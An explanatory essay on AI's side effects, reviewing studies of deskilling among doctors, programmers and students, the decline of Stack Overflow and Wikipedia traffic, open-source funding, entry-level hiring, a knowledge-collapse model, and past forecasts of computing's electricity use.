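People learn partly by getting stuck, making mistakes and correcting them. An assistant that immediately supplies the right answer completes the task but removes this practice. Because the answers are correct, someone inspecting the finished work can't tell that the practice was missed.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this adds up. Suppose that someone who does all their tasks unaided closes 10% of the gap between their present skill and full mastery each week, and proportionally less if they do only some tasks unaided. Everyone also forgets 2% of their skill each week. If p is the share of tasks done without AI, skill eventually settles at

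0.1p ÷ (0.1p + 0.02)

The table follows an expert who starts at 83%, the level that full practice maintains, and a newcomer who starts at zero.

| Tasks done without AI | Expert after six months | Newcomer after six months | Both eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83% | 80% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 61% | 71% |
| 20% | 62% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% | 18% | 33% |
| 0% | 49% | 0% | 0% |

In the model, an expert who gives half the work to AI loses little skill, and even one who stops practicing entirely keeps more than half their skill for some months. Newcomers are affected much more because they have no earlier skill to rely on. But the model assumes that people learn nothing from work that AI does for them, which is too pessimistic if they study the answers. The experiments suggest that studying the answers makes a large difference.

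### Doctors working without the software

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the margin of error on this six-point fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

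A fall of that size would matter to patients, because some missed adenomas develop into cancer. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so the patients whom doctors examined without the software after it arrived may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also short enough for seasonal changes to affect the result.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

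| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after taking the software away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. A doctor who alternates between working with and without AI may search less carefully without it, then recover after a few weeks of working only unaided. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is not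 much smaller than the fall in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Trainees should have improved during the study anyway, since on average well over a year passed between their first and last phases. A result of "no change" could therefore mean that AI prevented some learning. Pedersen and colleagues raise the same concern about a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after their hospital introduced it.

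### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people acquire a skill when AI helps them with the work. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and on average did not finish the tasks significantly faster. However, everyone in the AI group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time.

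The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from having to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted its members by how they had used the chatbot.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
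| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The first and last rows would look almost the same to a manager, because AI wrote the code in both. But these groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so the table does not prove that asking for explanations would have helped the others.

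### School mathematics with two kinds of tutor

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school to different types of help with mathematics. The pupils practised in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group had an ordinary chatbot similar to ChatGPT, another had a version that used advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual materials, such as textbooks.

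KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse on a test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more, but scored about the same on the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

A teacher who saw only the practice work would have ranked both AI groups well above the group without AI. The guided version avoided the harm. This is good evidence that design matters, because the pupils, school and subject were the same. But the guided version did not improve learning, despite the very large gain in practice scores.

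### Tutors that helped and a tutor that may have harmed

Several larger trials reported results in 2026. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A student at the 50th percentile would move to about the 60th with a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, or to about the 36th with a loss of 0.37.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classrooms, chosen at random, used the company's tutor in about half their lessons for eight weeks. They introduced the topic, had pupils work with the tutor in pairs, and then led a discussion. Test scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained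 most.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils who were behind in mathematics at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two school years. Those in randomly chosen grades practised on the learning site Khan Academy, with an AI tutor that withheld answers and asked questions. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for the same practice without AI. Nearly every pupil tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. The tutor may therefore have had very little effect, good or bad.

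The worst result came from the University of Maryland, where Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Students whose instructor offered the AI tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students in sections of the same course without it. Their recorded participation in online activities, such as discussions and quizzes, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. About 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% were for feedback on the student's own work.

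The tutor itself probably did not cause the whole loss, because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, highlights the paper's figure that only about 15% of students with access ever tried the tutor. If the whole loss came from them, each user would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to drop from the middle of the class into the bottom 1%. Instructors may have changed how they taught once their course had a tutor, or the instructors in the two groups may have differed from the start, since 30 is a small number to divide at random. Across all courses, including those without an exact match, the estimated fall was 0.29 and was not significant at the 5% level. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university has not yet released the tool more widely.

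A fourth trial, with 7,200 students, suggests the opposite. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to build AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied science and mathematics, and randomly chose which classes would get them first. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations, though the margins of error extend down almost to zero. Instructors chose which exams would count before they knew their group, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result.

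| Trial | How students came to use AI | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers built lessons around it, and 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Optional, during required practice | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Maryland | Optional, and about 15% tried it | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | Instructors designed tools for their own classes | +0.26 to +0.32 |

In both trials with clear gains, teachers decided what students used the AI for. Most instructors in Li and colleagues' trial required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they saw an answer. In Sierra Leone, only 2% of the tutor's messages gave a direct solution. The Maryland tutor gave answers directly by default. It also had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it on at the end of term.

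The Tennessee tutor withheld answers, but pupils mostly ignored it. A tutor seems to need both a design that leaves the thinking to pupils and a reason for them to use it. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils. The most promising results on a test a week later came when pupils had AI help and had to answer several questions in a row correctly before moving on, though those gains were only marginally significant.

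The trials differ in too many other ways to settle the matter. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, so a tutor there may fill a larger gap. The Tennessee pupils' schoolmates in other grades often had mathematics software too, which would make any advantage smaller. The Maryland trial used final grades, while the others used tests. A better experiment would give the same tutor to similar classes and vary only whether teachers built lessons around it.

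### What happens over years

All of these studies are short compared with a career. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz within about an hour, and most of the tutor trials lasted a few weeks or one term. The Tennessee trial lasted two years but provides little evidence about heavy use of AI. Most of the experiments used chatbots from 2023 to 2025. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, because a programmer who hands over a whole task doesn't even have to work out what to ask.

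*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closest to a long-run study. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025, and looks for a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two major international contests. Among newer users who qualified for one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI.

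One explanation is that strong programmers use AI to practise better while others use it to avoid practice. But the users chose for themselves how to use AI, so people who were losing interest may have both learned less and used more AI. Codeforces also does not supervise its contests, so some users may have had AI help in them.

Better data may not be available soon. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people use AI, while usage records cover that scale but don't show whether anyone learned. For example, an AI company can count the programs its customers write in a year, but it can't tell from that count how many customers could still write one without AI.

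Nearly all of these studies test people without the tool. This is the right way to measure unaided skill, but it leaves out anything people learned about working with AI. A low score matters only if someone will need to do the work without AI.

### When lost skill harms other people

Societies have lost many skills without much regret. Few people can shoe a horse, and few need to. Losing a skill becomes a social harm when other people still depend on somebody having it, which can happen in at least three situations:

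- AI fails or is unavailable, and a person has to do the work.
- Somebody has to check AI's output and can't do so without the skill.
- Somebody has to train the next generation.

How much the first situation matters depends on how often AI is unavailable. Suppose AI raises a doctor's detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, but relying on it lowers the rate by 6 points when it is off. Patients as a group then benefit if the software is on in more than 43% of examinations. For a doctor whom AI does not help, like the experienced ones in Norway, any loss of skill is a harm with no offsetting benefit.

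The total harm also depends on how many people lose the skill at once. A doctor who is out of practice can refer a difficult patient to a colleague, unless every colleague has relied on the same software for years and it fails for all of them on the same day. Each doctor may have been right to use AI for their own patients, but together they have lost the backup skills that no single doctor was responsible for maintaining.

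Checking works differently, because the reviewers' skill matters every day. If an AI system completes 10,000 tasks a year and makes mistakes in 1% of them, reviewers who catch 80% of the mistakes let 20 through. If their skill declines until they catch only 40%, they let 60 through, although the AI is as good as before. If the AI's error rate then fell to 0.3%, 18 mistakes would get through, fewer than at the start. Better AI can make up for weaker reviewers, but it has to improve faster than they decline. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying here because the programmers with AI fell furthest behind in finding faults, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do.

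The loss of teachers takes the longest to appear. If 3% of a profession's experts retire each year and nobody replaces them, about half remain after 23 years, and the work may seem fine for most of that time. Companies that hire fewer beginners because AI does the simple tasks would have the same effect, even if everyone already in the profession kept their skills.

### Calculators, satellite navigation and autopilots

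People have worried about lost skills before, often needlessly. In a 2003 review of 54 studies, Aimee Ellington found that calculators did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills, even in tests without them, and that pupils improved when they used calculators in both lessons and tests. The evidence on satellite navigation is less reassuring. In a 2020 study of 50 drivers, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who used it more had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used it more in between had declined more steeply. That sample is very small, and even if the effect is real, the usual consequence of failed navigation is arriving late.

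These examples support the view that many lost skills do little harm. But a calculator almost never miscalculates, and schools still teach arithmetic. AI makes mistakes that look like good work, and it can also do the part of a task that a calculator leaves to the pupil, such as deciding which sum to do.

Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they supervise a machine that does most of the flying and have to take over when it can't. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered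 more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

The study was small and did not follow pilots over time, so it can't show how much skill each had lost. Still, it suggests that physical skills last longer than mental ones, which matters because language models mostly take over mental work.

An automation failure can be catastrophic when the people who must take over lack practice. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators noted that the pilots had not trained to fly by hand at high altitude.

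Flying nevertheless became much safer over the decades as automation spread, partly because of the automation. Airlines also test their pilots regularly in simulators, and since 2013 the US aviation regulator has urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Automation has thus been compatible with safety in an industry that measures manual skill and pays to maintain it. Most of the offices and hospitals that now use AI don't measure how well their staff work without it or pay to maintain that skill.

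## Public resources and careers that lose people to AI

People also preserve skills by sharing them, for instance by answering strangers' questions online or training beginners at work. Both depend on a steady supply of people who need help. A programmer who asks an AI system about an error instead of posting on a public forum gets an answer sooner, but the forum loses the question and an answer that other people would have found later. As more people switch, experts have less reason to visit, and anyone who still relies on the forum waits longer for a reply, much as train passengers wait longer when a wider road draws other passengers away. AI systems may eventually get worse too, because they learned a lot about programming from such forums.

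### Questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 207,204 new questions in March 2014, its busiest month. In July 2026 it received 1,442, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*.

The strongest evidence that AI caused part of this fall comes from the first months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. It estimated that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to those sites. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal version (del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) put the fall at about 25% within six months.

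Questions on Stack Overflow had been declining since about 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. That earlier decline was too slow to explain the recent fall. Figures in Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* imply that the site still received roughly 120,000 questions a month around the time of ChatGPT's release. The monthly number had therefore fallen by about 6% a year from its peak until then, and has fallen by about 70% a year since. At the old rate, the site would have received nearly 100,000 questions in July 2026. Many users also blame hostile moderators and a policy of accepting only "high-quality" questions, according to Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall*. This doesn't explain the speed of the recent fall either, but unfriendly moderation probably made people quicker to leave once they had an alternative.

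Many programmers would say the AI systems that replaced the site are better, because they answer in seconds and never close a question as a duplicate. Early data support this view. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, posts on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%. If the missing posts mostly repeated already answered questions, the public lost little.

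In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to grade Stack Overflow questions about Python. Advanced questions rose from 15% of the total before ChatGPT to 54% three years later, and basic ones fell from 33% to 7%. They conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while more complex knowledge persists. But the number of questions on the whole site had fallen to 3,862 in December 2025, by Techzine's count. If the Python shares hold across the site, advanced questions fell from roughly 18,000 a month to about 2,000.

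*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) notes that programmers may still be working through those problems in private chats and company wikis, which researchers can't count. The next person with the same problem can't search them either. An AI company might train on the chats, but nobody outside the company could read or correct the explanations in them.

So far the loss of questions has not visibly held AI back. Koren and colleagues cite a benchmark of real programming problems on which the best model solved 2% in 2024 and a later model in the same family solved 74% by early 2026. Models can also learn from documentation and source code, and by running programs to see whether they work. The loss of public answers is more likely to matter when a new product has a fault that its documentation doesn't mention.

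### Readers of Wikipedia and news sites

Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share of its users. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, reported that human page views were about 8% lower than a year earlier. Pew Research Center reports that the foundation attributes the decline to generative AI and AI search summaries, and that bots viewed Wikipedia's pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports the foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors.

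A fall in reading does not necessarily cause an equal fall in writing, because someone who only wants to check a date was unlikely to edit the article. But research by Lyu and colleagues suggests that people read and write less about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows above its search results, reduced Wikipedia's visitors from search by about 5%, according to a University of Washington paper described in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026). Google disputes the measure. Since many readers arrive by other routes, a 5% loss of search visitors would explain only part of an 8% fall in page views. Chatbots may account for some of the rest.

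News publishers are probably more exposed to lost traffic, because many earn advertising money from each visit. Pew found that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears. Summaries may appear mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, in which case this finding would overstate their effect. If publishers lose enough income to cut their reporting, the summaries will also have less to draw on.

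### Open-source projects without visible users

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and modify. Its maintainers often earn little from it directly, but people who read the documentation may later hire them or buy a related product. Koren and colleagues argue that AI removes this source of income. In "vibe coding", a person describes a program, and an AI agent chooses the open-source packages and writes the code. The person may never learn which packages it used.

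One example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for designing web pages. Its downloads kept rising, but its creator said in January 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023, and revenue by close to 80%. Revenue fell twice as much as visits, so the loss of readers was probably not the only cause. AI can now produce the kind of ready-made designs the company sells, which may also have reduced sales.

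In Koren and colleagues' model, AI lowers the cost of writing new software, which encourages developers to publish more of it. But AI also reduces developers' reward, which Koren and colleagues assume is proportional to the share of users who deal with a package directly. If 70% of use goes through AI, the cost of development falls by about 12%. That would make up for an 11% fall in reward, but the reward falls by 70%. The model's formulas then imply 70% fewer published packages and a loss of about 36% in the value that users get from the software, even after counting the convenience of AI.

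The result depends on that assumption about rewards. Organisations already contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly as employees' working time, and those employees' salaries don't depend on who reads the documentation. Koren and colleagues calculate that 84% of maintainers' income would have to come from such sources to keep development at its old level, and they think many projects fall well short. The percentages are rough because the figure for how easily users switch between packages comes from a study of video games.

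AI brought curl more bug reports than its maintainers could handle, which also complicates the claim that AI users stop reporting back. Those reports brought in no money, however, so a project can have too many reports and still lack income.

### First jobs

Experienced workers are a shared resource too. A company that trains a beginner pays for the early mistakes, and a competitor may later hire the trained worker. If AI can do the beginner's tasks, each company saves money by hiring only experienced people, but eventually there are fewer of them to hire.

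Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, look for early signs of this in ADP payroll records, which cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

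Employment of young people fell mainly because companies hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising. This pattern is consistent with an effect of AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive.

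Critics have proposed other causes. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes beginners harder to train. The pandemic also disrupted the education of people who are now looking for their first jobs. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for each factor.

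| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 |
| All three | −8 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates seem a weak explanation, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argued in a February reply to critics. The gap kept widening after rates peaked, although the adjustment for rates relies on data from before 2020 and may miss how the latest rises affected office work. Education matters more. Adjusting for it could remove a false effect or hide a real one, because AI is good at what universities teach, so exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs.

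Timing is another difficulty. Exposed occupations did unusually well during the pandemic and had been losing that advantage since mid-2020. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute about 13 points of the 30-point fall since then to the end of the boom. The other 17 points took these occupations below their 2018 and 2019 position.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey. ADP's sample has a higher share of large firms and exposed occupations than the country as a whole. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring at these firms, but 19% is a poor estimate of its effect on young Americans in general.

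Students may already be reacting. Business Standard (2026) reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data released on 29 October. Students could be responding to the job market or to predictions about AI, and the enrolment data don't show which. If hiring recovers while they are studying something else, employers will face a shortage of graduates that AI's actual effect on jobs did not justify.

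### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, apply similar reasoning to knowledge in general. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains their model with the example of an investor, who needs general knowledge, such as how shares differ from bonds, and specific knowledge, such as how much risk they can afford. The model has four main assumptions:

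1. Specific advice is useless without general knowledge.
2. People acquire both kinds through the same effort, but only the specific kind motivates them. The general knowledge they add mostly benefits others, so it is an externality.
3. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.
4. AI gives specific advice but discovers nothing general.

Better advice from AI leads people to study less, so they add less to the stock of general knowledge. As that stock shrinks, studying one's own case becomes less useful, and people study even less.

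Whether this ends in collapse depends partly on the elasticity of learning effort with respect to its reward. When the stock is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to its square, while the effort people choose to make is proportional to the stock raised to half the elasticity. If the stock halves, maintaining it takes a quarter of the previous effort. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half their previous effort, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they make only an eighth, and the stock shrinks towards zero.

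The outcome depends on whether the elasticity of effort with respect to the reward is above 4, the value at which a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 34%. Above 4, a society with enough general knowledge can keep it while AI's advice is only moderately accurate. Once the advice passes a certain accuracy, that stable state disappears and knowledge declines to zero from any starting level.

Nobody has measured this elasticity for learning, and Kallel and El Louadi treat it as the crucial unknown. But in the model, accurate AI can do great harm even when the elasticity is low. The table applies Acemoglu and colleagues' equations with an elasticity of 1 and invented values for everything else. A decision succeeds only if the person gets both the general and the specific parts right.

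| Accuracy of AI advice | Learning effort (no AI = 100) | General part right | Specific part right | Decision succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 100 | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| 1 | 39 | 55% | 79% | 44% |
| 2 | 17 | 49% | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 2 | 32% | 98% | 31% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 14% | 99.9% | 14% |

Moderately accurate AI improves decisions here, but very accurate AI makes them worse than they would be without AI. General knowledge declines steadily as AI improves, without a sudden collapse.

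The fourth assumption matters most. If AI also discovers general knowledge, at just 5% of the rate at which people added it before AI, the success rate in the last row rises from 14% to 40%, which is better than without AI. Acemoglu and colleagues show in an extension that, with such discoveries, general knowledge no longer falls to zero but is still lower when AI's advice is more accurate. That is correct, but the remaining loss may be small enough to accept.

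AI already discovers new results in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, so the assumption is wrong there. The assumption is more plausible in fields such as medicine, where people learn much of what they know by treating patients and checking an idea can take years. The model therefore gives reason to worry about particular fields, but little reason to expect human knowledge as a whole to collapse.

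Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone as alike and assumes that generations do not overlap. In reality, older people pass on what they know and some people study because they enjoy it, both of which would slow the decline. But enthusiasts need an audience, and those on Stack Overflow can only answer questions if other people post them.

AI could also help people share what they learn, and in the model better sharing always makes society better off. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that whether AI helps depends on how it pools information. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data reliably improve learning, but replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

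### Which losses people could reverse

Lost clicks look easiest to recover, because a search company can change its results page in a day. Wikipedia still has most of its readers, and its articles remain free to copy. Claessens (2026) reports in *Wikipédia nourrit les IA, mais l'encyclopédie peut-elle survivre à leur appétit ?* that the Wikimedia Foundation presented a plan in July 2026 to keep the encyclopedia from disappearing behind chatbots. Abandoned open-source code also stays available, so a new maintainer can take over if somebody pays for the work.

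Hiring can recover within a year or two, but a new student takes about four years to graduate and longer to become an expert. American computing enrolment fell after the dot-com crash of the early 2000s and later grew well beyond its old peak. People who did not get a first job in the field during the downturn may have settled into other careers.

Stack Overflow would be harder to revive. Its old answers remain online, but they go out of date as software changes, and a person who returns alone to ask a question will find few experts to answer it. A large group would have to come back at once, which is unlikely while AI gives most of them good answers. If AI stopped doing so, they would all have a reason to return, and they might be able to rebuild the site, since programmers built it from nothing in 2008.

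## Which side effects of AI could have been forecast

By the time anyone could measure how quickly programmers were leaving Stack Overflow, the site was already hard to revive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, businesses, habits and laws have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

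Better forecasts would make the dilemma less severe only if somebody acted on them. British officials had evidence of induced traffic in the 1930s but mostly left induced traffic out of road appraisals until the 1990s.

A forecast of a side effect can be right in some respects and wrong in others, so it helps to grade four parts separately:

- direction: whether something will rise or fall
- size: by how much
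- timing: when it will happen, and how fast
- form: whom it will affect, where and how.

The royal commission was right that cars would harm people outside them, but wrong about the form.

### Half the grid by 2009

Some forecasts of computers' electricity use are now old enough to check. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity and that computing of all kinds used 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) collects the emails and letters that the article prompted.

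Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week. They put this at about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, although the multiplication gives 624. Energy researchers replied that a PC and monitor drew about 150 watts, which gives 94 kilowatt-hours a year for the same hours of use. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues replaced such assumptions with measured values in *Initial comments on "The Internet Begins with Coal"* (1999). Their corrections cut the estimate for the internet by about a factor of eight, to roughly 1% of the country's electricity.

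Mills defended his figures before Congress. Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, answered that all office, telecommunications and network equipment used about 3% of American electricity, even counting the electricity needed to manufacture it. National statistics also contradicted Mills, since growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and 1995 to 2.1% a year afterwards, while internet use soared. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a slide from NASEO (2026), the association of state energy officials. That figure excludes the computers on people's desks, but no plausible count of those would bring the total near half.

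Huber and Mills were right about the direction of electricity use for several years. American data centres roughly doubled their use between 2000 and 2005, according to *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Huber and Mills got the size wrong mainly because their starting figures were wrong, and anyone with a power meter could have checked those figures in 1999.

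### Why the reassuring forecasts failed too

Growth in electricity use then nearly stopped. American data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, little more than in 2010. Forecasters had expected data centres' worldwide use to rise 70% between 2010 and 2018. Eric Masanet and four colleagues, including Koomey, found in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that it rose 6%, although data centres were doing 6.5 times as much computing.

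Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use*, reports that servers became about four times as energy-efficient and that companies needed only a fifth as many servers for the same number of tasks, largely because they stopped leaving machines half idle. Some of these gains can happen only once, because a company that has moved its idle servers into a well-run cloud data centre can't save that electricity again.

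As Koomey (2021) stresses in *Our new article published today in Joule*, growth in data traffic need not raise energy use, because energy use also depends on how fast efficiency improves. This makes energy use very hard to predict. From 2010 to 2018, computing grew by about 26% a year and the electricity used per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year, so the two changes almost cancelled. The table holds the efficiency improvement at its 2010–2018 rate and varies only the growth in computing.

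| Growth in computing per year | Change in electricity use after eight years |
|---|---|
| 20% | −30% |
| 26% (actual) | +6% |
| 35% | +79% |

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast efficiency would improve, but was wrong by nine percentage points about the growth in computing, would have predicted a large rise instead of a flat line. People who raised the alarm tended to underestimate how fast efficiency would improve, while those who later offered reassurance underestimated how fast computing would grow.

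Masanet and colleagues wrote that known efficiency measures could absorb one more doubling of demand if industry and governments kept up their efforts. Demand had been doubling about every three years over the previous eight, so this reassurance held only until about 2021. They also warned against complacency, as Tasoff (2020) reported in *The World's Data Plan*.

In the United States the flat period had already ended. Servers with graphics chips for AI became a significant part of the stock in 2017, and data centres' electricity use rose to 76 terawatt-hours in 2018 and 176 in 2023. A 2016 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave several scenarios up to 2020, in which use stayed constant or fell. Actual use from 2018 to 2020 was higher than in any of them, because none allowed for the rise of AI. Even experts who are right about one decade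 can be surprised by the next. All five researchers who wrote the 2020 study also worked on the laboratory's 2024 report, which documents the change.

### The footprint of training

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, made a more specific forecast in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022). They first corrected a 2019 estimate by researchers outside Google that one automated search for a better language model emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a figure that more than a thousand papers had cited. The true figure was 3.2 tonnes. The earlier researchers had assumed older chips and an average data centre, and had misunderstood how the search worked.

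Patterson and colleagues recommended using efficient models, specialised chips, cloud data centres and locations with clean electricity. Together these four practices cut the energy needed to train one well-known model to the same quality by a factor of 83 in four years, and its emissions by a factor of 747. They also found that machine learning used between 10 and 15% of Google's energy in one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They predicted that if everyone in the field adopted the four practices, total emissions from training would level off and then shrink before 2030.

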